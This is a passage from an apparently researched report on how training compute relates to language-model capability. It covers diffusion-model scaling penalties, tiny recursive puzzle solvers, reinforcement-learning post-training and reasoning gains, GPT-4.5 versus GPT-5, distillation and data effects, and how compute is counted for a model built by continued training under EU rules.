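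Wang and colleagues removed this mismatch in the largest study so far, with about 1,700 models and budgets of up to 10^20 FLOP. Using a method from Turok and colleagues (2026), they revealed the true tokens in the order the model itself would have chosen and recorded the probability it gave to each. This gives an exact loss for the model as people use it. They also tried block diffusion, with either a single network or one split into a part that reads the finished text and a part that repairs the current block.

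| Design | Penalty by the usual bound | Penalty by exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion over the whole text | 17.8× | 12.8× |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, single network | 16.5× | 9.6× |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, split network | 12.0× | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, split network | 7.1× | 4.6× |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, split network | 4.2× | 3.0× |

Exact scoring cut the masked model's compute penalty by more than a quarter without any change to the model. On the fitted lines, its loss at 10^20 FLOP was about 2.83 with the usual bound and 2.78 with exact scoring, compared with 2.38 for the ordinary model. The 0.05 difference has a large effect on the compute penalty because loss falls slowly as compute increases.

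A block of one token would be an ordinary language model, so shrinking the blocks closes the gap partly by making the model less like a diffusion model, and it loses some of diffusion's speed. Wang and colleagues calculate that blocks of 8 to 32 tokens suit the chips that serve mid-sized groups of users, so the realistic penalty for a current design is 5 to 8 times. The single-network version of block diffusion processes a clean and a corrupted copy of every passage, so the 6ND rule would give about half of its true training compute.

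A fairer loss may still be a poor guide to capability. Sahoo and colleagues trained an ordinary model and three diffusion models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 2.1 trillion tokens. The ordinary model came first on all six multiple-choice tests. On school science questions it scored 73%, while the uniform model scored 53% and the masked model 51%. But after further training on school mathematics, the uniform model led on GSM8K with 65.8%, ahead of the ordinary model (62.9%) and the masked model (58.8%), although its loss scaled worse than either of theirs. With 1,319 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lead over the ordinary model is suggestive at best. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, average scores on eight benchmarks ranked the designs in nearly the same order as their exact losses did. Unfair loss comparisons therefore explain part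 of the penalty for diffusion models, but not most of it.

### Whether the penalty changes with scale

The penalty hardly changes with scale when measured by the usual bound, because the exponents are almost equal. Wang and colleagues fit exponents of 0.0618 for the ordinary model and 0.0623 for the masked one, consistent with the nearly parallel lines in the earlier studies. When measured by exact loss, the masked model's exponent is 0.0659, and the penalty shrinks by about 14% with every tenfold increase in compute. It would fall from 12.8 at 10^20 FLOP to about 7 at 10^24.

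That extrapolation deserves little weight. Over the budgets Wang and colleagues tested, the difference in exponents changes the loss by only about 1%, while individual points deviate from the fitted lines by up to 0.5%, and each model had only one training run. They also trained three designs with 3 × 10^20 FLOP to check the fitted lines. The losses were about 1.1% higher than predicted, probably because the formula has no loss floor, but the gaps between diffusion and ordinary models were almost exactly as predicted. Even if the shrinking is real, it is slow, at about C^−0.07. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM depends much more strongly on scale.

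von Rütte and colleagues are more optimistic about diffusion at large scale. They fitted exponents of 0.050 for masked and 0.052 for uniform diffusion, and their formulas predicted the losses of models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, 50 times the largest budget in the fit. They suggest that diffusion could eventually overtake ordinary models because its loss floor looks lower. They trained no ordinary models themselves, though, and compared their results with a trend published by DeepSeek for different data and a different tokenizer. They warn that the two kinds of loss are not directly comparable. A survey, *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), still lists it as an open question whether diffusion models follow comparable scaling laws when data are plentiful.

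The penalty can also reverse on particular tasks. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the training FLOP that small models needed to reach a set score on artificial tasks. Masked models could not reliably learn to infer a linear rule from examples, which ordinary models learned easily, but they did well on Sudoku, where ordinary models failed. A Sudoku grid has no natural left-to-right order and is easier to solve by starting with the squares that the clues settle.

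### One small network, many passes

Recursive networks are designed even more closely around the puzzles they solve. The main test is ARC-AGI, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the original, ARC-AGI-1.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with only two layers. Its inputs are the puzzle, the current answer and a scratch state, a set of numbers that holds intermediate work. The network updates the scratch state several times from these inputs, then uses the new state to revise the answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives a limit of 16 improvement steps. Unlike a linear recurrent layer, which carries its state from one token to the next, the TRM updates its state repeatedly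 on the same puzzle.

The TRM simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), also from 2025, which uses two networks that update at different rates. Both models learned from scratch on puzzles like those in the benchmark, without pretraining on text.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40% | 5% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |

The HRM scores come from *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) and *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, the TRM beat most large language models of the time on both tests, including DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The change from HRM to TRM is also an ablation, an experiment that removes a part to see whether it matters. One shared network did better than two, so the HRM's hierarchy was not essential.

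These networks use more compute than their parameter count suggests, because they reuse the same parameters on every pass. Suppose the TRM runs 15 passes per improvement step on a grid of 900 squares, the largest that ARC-AGI allows. The 6ND rule, with the passes included, gives 6 × 7 million × 15 × 900, or about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per step. A billion training steps would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 45 times the figure for a single forward pass per step, but less than 1/60,000 of the training compute for Llama 3.1-405B.

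### What the puzzle scores depend on

The scores depend heavily on preparation for this one test. Developers train the networks on the benchmark's own puzzle types and enlarge the small training set (about 1,000 examples for the HRM) with many altered copies, for example with colours swapped or the grid rotated. These copies teach the network that colour and orientation rarely matter, which a general model has to learn elsewhere. The TRM also stores a separate learned set of numbers for each puzzle, as *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* describes. It has no such set for a new puzzle, so it needs further training before it can attempt that puzzle.

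These networks have no demonstrated use outside grid puzzles such as ARC-AGI, Sudoku and mazes. They cannot read a question in English or write a program. These limits are reasons not to call the networks generally capable, but their scores are still evidence that a specialized model can do well on a narrow test with very little compute.

General models have since moved far ahead of the TRM on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored a verified 92.5% in July 2026, against 8% for the TRM. The TRM's developer measured its score itself, but different test conditions could hardly explain an 84-point gap. The comparison cannot show how much of Sol's lead came from training compute, because Sol differs from the TRM in almost everything else too.

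### Narrow scores and broad indices

The TRM scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 than some language models trained with far more compute, so estimates of its training compute or general ability based on that score alone would be badly wrong. Ruan and colleagues' method of predicting performance on hard tasks from simple benchmarks would also fail, because the TRM cannot be run on most of those benchmarks.

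A combined index is much harder to raise this way, because a high value requires good scores on tests of science, programming, mathematics and common sense, and a developer would have to build a specialist for each. Nobody has shown a model that scores well across such a range with a tiny fraction of the usual compute. The TRM has too few benchmark scores to be included in the index that Ho and colleagues built.

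## Reasoning models and reinforcement learning after pretraining

The Tiny Recursive Model gets more out of its few parameters by running them over the same puzzle many times. Reasoning models do something similar with text by writing out long reasoning before they answer, so each answer takes far more computation than an ordinary model's. Developers train them to do this after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In early reasoning models, the extra training greatly improved many benchmark scores while adding little to the total training FLOP.

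### Learning from checked attempts

In pretraining, the text itself supplies the right answer at every token. Reinforcement learning supplies only a verdict on a finished attempt:

1. The training program gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
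3. A checker marks each attempt right or wrong.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the better attempts become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, for an average score of 0.25. In a common version of the method, training reinforces each right attempt with a weight of 0.75 (1 − 0.25) and discourages each wrong one with a weight of 0.25. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time.

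A model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without being shown how, although developers may start with written examples. Attempts in which the model works step by step, checks a result or drops a bad idea tend to be correct more often, so training makes such attempts more common and usually longer.

Generating a token takes only a forward pass (2 FLOP per active parameter), and training on it takes the usual 6. An attempt of T tokens by a model with N active parameters thus takes about 8NT FLOP, a quarter of it for generation. Generation usually takes more than a quarter of the chips' time, because the model writes tokens one at a time and the chips are idle for much of that time while data moves to and from memory. Multiplying chip-hours by the utilisation typical of pretraining will therefore overestimate the FLOP used in this stage.

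DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is one of the few reasoning models with a breakdown of training compute by stage. The notes published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put its pretraining at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the ordinary post-training of its base model DeepSeek-V3 at 1.2 × 10^23, and the further training that turned V3 into R1 at 6.1 × 10^23. That last stage is 15% of the total. If it consisted entirely of reinforcement learning, it would correspond to about 2 trillion tokens of attempts, compared with 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text.

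For other models, estimates of the share are close to guesses. Epoch AI assumed that post-training added at least 10% to the compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it used a range of 1% to 100%, which gives a total between 3.0 and 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used to train each new generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 still scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 150 compared to 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

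Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI moved its effort from pretraining to post-training. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, the new techniques let a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training perform about as well as an earlier one with $200 million and $2 million, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

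This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. The analysts attribute this to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning on a large model needs many costly experiments and a large stock of good tasks, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. On this account, OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though the analysts are unsure how much that mattered.

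The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's compute disagree by nearly a factor of ten:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
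|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | inferred from benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2 × 10^26 | ten times GPT-4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3–6 × 10^26 | 100 to 200 times DeepSeek-R1's pretraining |
| GPT-5 | about 6 × 10^25 (interval 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Epoch AI's estimate |

The lowest figure, from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, is probably too low. If it were right, the two models would have used about the same compute and there would be little to explain. Epoch AI compared GPT-4.5's scores only with those of models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. A model that is only about as efficient as Llama 3 will look smaller than it is when compared with more efficient ones. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5, at ten times GPT-4's compute, falls on it or slightly above. The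 highest figure comes from a comment under *How to update if pre-training is dead*.

By the middle estimate, GPT-5 used about 3.5 times less compute than GPT-4.5, but the upper end of GPT-5's interval reaches GPT-4.5's level. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for either model since, so the evidence that compute fell is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

### A gain of about ten

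Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) expresses that improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. In it, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model, then divided that by the compute of the reasoning model's presumed base. On GPQA Diamond, o1 matched an ordinary model with about 9 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, its presumed base, although o1 probably took less than 20% more compute to train.

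The analysis also covered later OpenAI models and two more benchmarks, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. It compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its longest thinking setting, the gain on Mock AIME was 4 times the gain on GPQA Diamond.

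Several of the inputs are doubtful. Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and that o3 was built from GPT-4o, though o3 may have come from GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's compute is unknown, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Ho and Berg also ignored improvements in pretraining over the same period, which they say could make their estimate of the gain too low.

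The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that allows a rough check. Ho and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute within a Llama family adds about 0.39 units of capability, or about 9 points on the published index. Dividing each pair's gap on the index by 9 gives the number of tenfold compute increases that would produce the same gain. The index values are those Epoch AI used in September 2026.

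| Earlier model → later model | Training compute (FLOP) | Index | Compute growth that would give the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3.4 → 4.0 × 10^24 | 133.1 → 139.7 | 5× |
| Kimi K2 → Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.0 → 4.2 × 10^24 | 140.6 → 146.1 | 4× |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 1–5 × 10^25 → under 20% more | 129.4 → 142.7 | 30× |
| GPT-4.5 → GPT-5 | 0.6–6 × 10^26 → about 6 × 10^25 | 137.6 → 150.0 | 24× |

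The figure for GPT-5 could be anywhere from 15 to 80, depending on which Llama slope is used, and the Llama models are much weaker than most models in the table. Some pairs are also less clean comparisons than others. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an early version of R1, which probably narrows the gap between the two. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.5 in its data and design as well as its post-training. Even so, a central estimate of 10 fits all four rows reasonably well.

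### Where reasoning helps little

Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, while scores on most rose by more than 5 percentage points. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little gain from o1-preview in personal writing and editing. On such tasks the compute-equivalent gain is about 1, or below 1 if the reasoning model does worse.

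The obvious explanation is that a program can mark a maths answer but cannot easily mark a story, so reinforcement learning gets less feedback on writing. Ho and Berg think this is broadly right but point to exceptions. Reasoning models also do better on VPCT, which involves images, and several beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, although GPT-4.5 was known for its writing and probably had more training compute. They also warn of a selection effect, since benchmarks favour questions with easily checked answers, on which reasoning models do best.

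### A faster rise since 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that set a record when they came out, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before the bend (90% interval 6 to 11) and 15.5 after it (13 to 18).

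The fit puts the bend at 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. Its 90% interval ends on 19 August, also before that release, which seems to count against the idea that reasoning models caused the change. But the fit uses lines that must meet, so it cannot show a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later models, and the best used separate lines that need not meet for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

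Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the trend line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and the line for non-reasoning models rises 6. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was already nearly 5 points higher. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, so a fit that requires them to meet must place the change in slope months before the September jump.

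Progress accelerated on three of the four measures in the 2026 report: the index, a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, and the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration and was best fitted by a single straight line. In WeirdML, a model has to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. It also notes that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily miss a change.

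WeirdML is therefore weak evidence that the faster rise is confined to a narrow range of tasks. Stronger evidence is that the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The trend also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers began to use much more compute on each answer in the same months.

### How scores rise with reinforcement learning compute

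Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are much less well tested than those for pretraining. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but the compute axis had no numbers. Forecasters could tell from the chart that more training helped, but not how much improvement to expect from a given number of FLOP.

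Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which reports experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted training runs with an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The curve relates a model's score to C, the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The score starts at R₀ and rises toward a ceiling, A. C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the rise is. Some changes of method raised the ceiling, while others only brought the model to the same ceiling sooner. The curve also predicted the results of a run scaled up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

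As an invented example, take a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute (GPU-hours) | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% |

Extrapolating from only the two 16-point steps would give 72% at a million GPU-hours. Small runs can therefore be misleading unless they go far enough to show the curve flattening.

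These curves cannot yet be combined with the pretraining laws. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts loss, while the curve above predicts the share of problems solved. Both R₀ and A depend on the pretrained model, but there seems to be no published law for how the ceiling rises with pretraining compute. No one seems to have established how best to split a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning either.

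If Epoch AI's estimate is taken at face value, a tenfold increase in compute is worth the same at either stage, assumed here to be the 9 index points from above. Suppose three models each use 100 units of compute in total, with 1, 10 and 50 units going to reinforcement learning. The models with 10 and 50 units would score about 9 and 13 points higher than the model with 1. The 13-point difference, at the same total compute, is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rule must fail at some point, because reinforcement learning has a ceiling, but the example shows that a FLOP total without a breakdown can hide a large difference in capability.

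The period in which post-training can grow without adding much to total compute also ends quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase raises total compute by only 9%, the second raises it by 82%, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. On this basis, Epoch AI expected the fast growth to last little more than a year, after which further gains would again need much more total compute.

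### One set of weights, many scores

A developer can also raise a finished model's score by letting it think for longer, which uses inference compute that isn't counted in the training total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a good example because users can switch its extended thinking on or off without changing the parameters. According to Epoch AI, extended thinking makes its answers 10 to 20 times longer. Ho and Berg compared the model's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and found that training and thinking time contributed about equally.

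If the total gain is a factor of 10 and its two parts contribute equally, each contributes a factor of √10, or about 3. Thinking time can therefore change the capability of a single trained model by about as much as a threefold difference in training compute would, or a tenfold difference if the total gain is 100. This uncertainty would remain even with a more precise estimate of training compute, which Epoch AI puts between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

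Scores differ less between a high reasoning setting and an even higher one. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that spend more compute on each question. On Epoch AI's index, o3-pro scores 0.5 points above o3, GPT-5 Pro 0.3 above GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro 3.0 above GPT-5.5. At 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, these differences are equivalent to training with 1.1 to 2.2 times as much compute. They are within the index's error bars, which are commonly 2 to 3 points either way.

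Longer thinking adds little compute on a benchmark but can add a lot when a model serves many users. Suppose that thinking lengthens the answers of a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-R1, from 1,000 tokens to 15,000. The extra 14,000 tokens take about 10^15 FLOP per answer. If thinking improves the model as much as tripling R1's training compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would, it avoids 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and the extra tokens use that much compute after about 8 billion answers. A company with a billion users, about as many as OpenAI has according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), would reach that total in eight days if each user got one such answer per day. The larger model would also use more compute per token, so the real break-even point comes later.

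### Whether the relation broke

GPT-5 led some observers to conclude that compute had stopped predicting capability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to follow the old trend, but it used less than its predecessor. GPT-4.5 had also disappointed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

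Other models show the same pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini was probably trained with no more than 10^25 FLOP, because a model of its likely size would have needed over 55 trillion tokens to reach that figure. It scores 146 on the index, nearly 9 points above GPT-4.5. Epoch AI has also stopped inferring the training compute of reasoning models from their scores. For ordinary models with known compute, estimates made this way are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

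These cases show that a line fitted to models from before September 2024 fails for reasoning models. Pretraining still had its expected effect, since GPT-4.5 scored about what the Llama 3 trend implied for its compute. GPT-4.5 disappointed because reasoning training, a rival technique, had come to need far less compute. Better data and design also account for part of the shift, since Kimi K2, which the comment under *How to update if pre-training is dead* classes as a non-reasoning model, scores 3 points above GPT-4.5 with a small fraction of its compute.

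The relation doesn't appear to hold for the models of 2024 and 2025 even when all training compute is counted, including post-training, although others argue that it does. R1's extra stage raised total compute by 18%, which at 9 points per tenfold increase should have added less than 1 point to the index, but the actual gap is 6.6 points. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used about 3 times GPT-4's compute, enough for about 4 points, but it scored 24 points higher.

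Counting all the compute a laboratory uses narrows the gap but does not close it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A fourfold annual increase predicts a gain of about 5 points a year, but the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year. This comparison is crude because in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its capacity to serve customers and much of the rest for experiments. Those experiments may have produced the better methods, in which case compute did drive the progress, but not through the FLOP of any single training run.

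It is more plausible that total compute matters again once post-training has grown large, but nobody outside the companies can test this yet. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, an index score of 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5. At the Llama slope, that rise would have taken about 60 times GPT-5's compute, or nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, if methods had stayed the same.

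No official training compute for Astra or its closed rivals seems to be public. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists estimates of company-wide spending, such as nearly $10 billion by Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, but these totals cannot be divided among models. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of about 10^27 FLOP for two other 2026 models, Anthropic's Mythos and one nicknamed Spud, assuming that 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months at 40% utilisation.

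## Distillation, better data and reused models, and how laws count their compute

Developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers, or continue training from the existing model's parameters. The new model then gains ability from computation that its own FLOP total leaves out, so an estimate of capability based on that total will be too low. The size of the error depends on which computation one counts, and EU regulators have had to specify what to count in some detail.

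### Learning from another model's output

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher", which is usually larger. Ordinary text shows only which token came next in one passage, whereas a teacher gives a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the word "antibiotics" follows a certain phrase 10% of the time. A model would need about 225 passages containing the phrase to learn that frequency to within 2 percentage points, but a good teacher supplies the 10% with a single passage. The training program adjusts the student to reduce

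loss = −Σ t_i ln s_i

where t_i and s_i are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token i. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can still train the student on text the teacher generates, called synthetic data. This text carries less information per token than the probabilities do, but the developer can choose its subject and difficulty, and can request thousands of worked solutions of a kind that is rare on the web.

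DistilBERT (2019), a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is an early example. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Because Google had to train BERT first, DistilBERT's ability depends on about 103% of BERT's training compute, but only the 3% appears in DistilBERT's own total.

The compute-equivalent gain has to be measured against an ordinary model that performs as well as DistilBERT, so it is not the same as the saving of about 33 times relative to BERT. Performance rises slowly with compute, so an ordinary model slightly worse than BERT might also have needed much less compute than BERT. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects further figures, but few of them use an ordinary model of equal performance as the baseline.

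| Example | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLLM, a distillation method | ordinary training, same performance | 2.5× |
| Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters | ChatGPT, one of its teachers | 10× |
| MiniMA | Llama 2-7B, its teacher | 50× |
| Reinforcement-learning agent with expert teachers ("kickstarting") | an agent trained from scratch, same performance | 9.6× fewer steps |
| Agents that reuse earlier agents' training ("reincarnation") | the earlier agent | 10–15× to match it, 2–5× to surpass it |

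The MiniLLM figure is the smallest, and the only one that comes from comparing language models at equal performance. Pistillo and Villalobos use a general figure of up to 10×, because a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher. But a smaller model saves compute in proportion to its size only if it trains on the same amount of text. Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that these experiments weren't designed to measure compute savings. The experiments all date from before 2025, so they are weak evidence about the students of today's much stronger models.

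Synthetic data takes compute to produce. Suppose a teacher with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, writes a trillion tokens for a dense student with 7 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 2 × 37 billion × 1 trillion = 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and training the student on it takes 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting only the student's training understates the total by a factor of 2.8, even without the teacher's own training.

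### How much progress comes from data

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI compared the two using the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, and estimated that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 32 to about 3,000.

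Design explains part of the factor of 32. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and by Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula, a model that balanced parameters and tokens would have matched its loss with about 60% of the compute. The newer model also uses a mixture of experts. If one expert in eight is active, Tian and colleagues' formula gives an efficiency gain of about 4 at this compute. Together, the two changes account for a factor of only about 6. Better data and reasoning training probably explain much of the rest, but this one comparison can't separate their effects. MMLU's questions have also been public since 2020, so some may have leaked into the newer model's training text.

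Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that data account for most of the measured gains in efficiency. Early developers trained on raw web text, while later ones filter and rewrite it, add synthetic text and choose the mixture to suit the tasks they want a model to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Network designs have changed less than the estimated rate of progress would suggest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, and progress of 10× a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient.

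Patel and Han's experiment supports the same conclusion, since six years of changes to the model recipe gave a gain of only 3.7×. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell 3× a year over those six years, the total reduction would be about 730×, which leaves a factor of nearly 200 for data and everything else. But the experiment's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, so it would have missed gains that appear only at larger scale.

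There is also evidence against Millidge's view. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, though the exclusion may have been incomplete because developers rarely publish everything they train on. In Gundlach and colleagues' account of progress up to 2023, only a factor of 6.5 is left for data, tokenizers and small innovations, but this relies on a long extrapolation of the LSTM's line.

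Anson Ho thinks that data and scale-dependent methods both matter, but that neither explanation is fully convincing. He notes that capability recently kept rising for a year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods need more compute to show their gains, so data are a better explanation for that year's rise. Reasoning training is another explanation.

Forecasters have more trouble correcting for data than for architecture. Researchers can often learn a model's design and measure its effect in small experiments, but most developers keep their training text private. Better data may also change how fast capability rises with compute, as well as raising it at a given amount of compute. A correction measured on small models would then fail for larger ones.

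### Continuing another developer's training

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information and runs a news agency, made Thomson-1.0-Large by further training Qwen3.5-397B, Alibaba's open hybrid model. Thomson-1.0-Large is a general model with extra training for legal, tax and journalistic work. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) counted the added compute with the EU's version of the hardware method. For the longest stage, this gives 128 chips × 1,021,968 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.85 utilisation = 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

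| Stage | What it does | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | trains on selected text | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| Preference training, two rounds | teaches the model to favour the better of two answers | 0.05 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | rewards good answers on short, varied tasks | 0.43 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | rewards good work on longer tasks | 1.60 × 10^23 |
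| Total | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The reinforcement-learning rows include the chips that ran other models as judges. Chen and colleagues estimated the first stage's 85% utilisation from their smaller model, and it is about twice what large training runs usually reach. The total would be 2.1 × 10^23 at 30% utilisation throughout and 7.1 × 10^23 at the chips' full speed.

Chen and colleagues put the chip cost of the final run under $450,000. On their own set of tests, the average rose from 73.0 for Qwen3.5 to 78.5 for Thomson, slightly above Anthropic's Sonnet 5 (75.7), which came out in June 2026. About a third of the rise comes from one measure, political neutrality, which is hardly a capability. It went from 51.5 to 97.3, and without it the average rises from 74.0 to 77.7. Thomson Reuters wrote many of the other tests, and several cover the work it trained the model for. Thomson's coding score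 fell from 43.9 to 39.9, while Sonnet 5 scored 57.4.

The 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP excludes all the compute Alibaba used for Qwen3.5. No figure for that compute appears to be public, but the 6ND rule gives about 1.0 × 10^11 FLOP per training token for the model's 17 billion active parameters. A plausible range for the number of training tokens is 14.8 trillion, as for DeepSeek-V3, to 29.2 trillion, as for MiniMax M2.

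| Assumed pretraining text | Base model (FLOP) | Base model plus Thomson's training | Thomson's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 31% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 23% |
| 30 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 13% |

Including the base model makes the total three to eight times larger. The true figure is probably higher, because the table leaves out Alibaba's post-training and the 6ND rule undercounts compute for mixture-of-experts models. If training used 30 trillion tokens and 17 FLOP per active parameter per token, the highest rate among Wan and colleagues' designs, the total would be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's 10^25 threshold.

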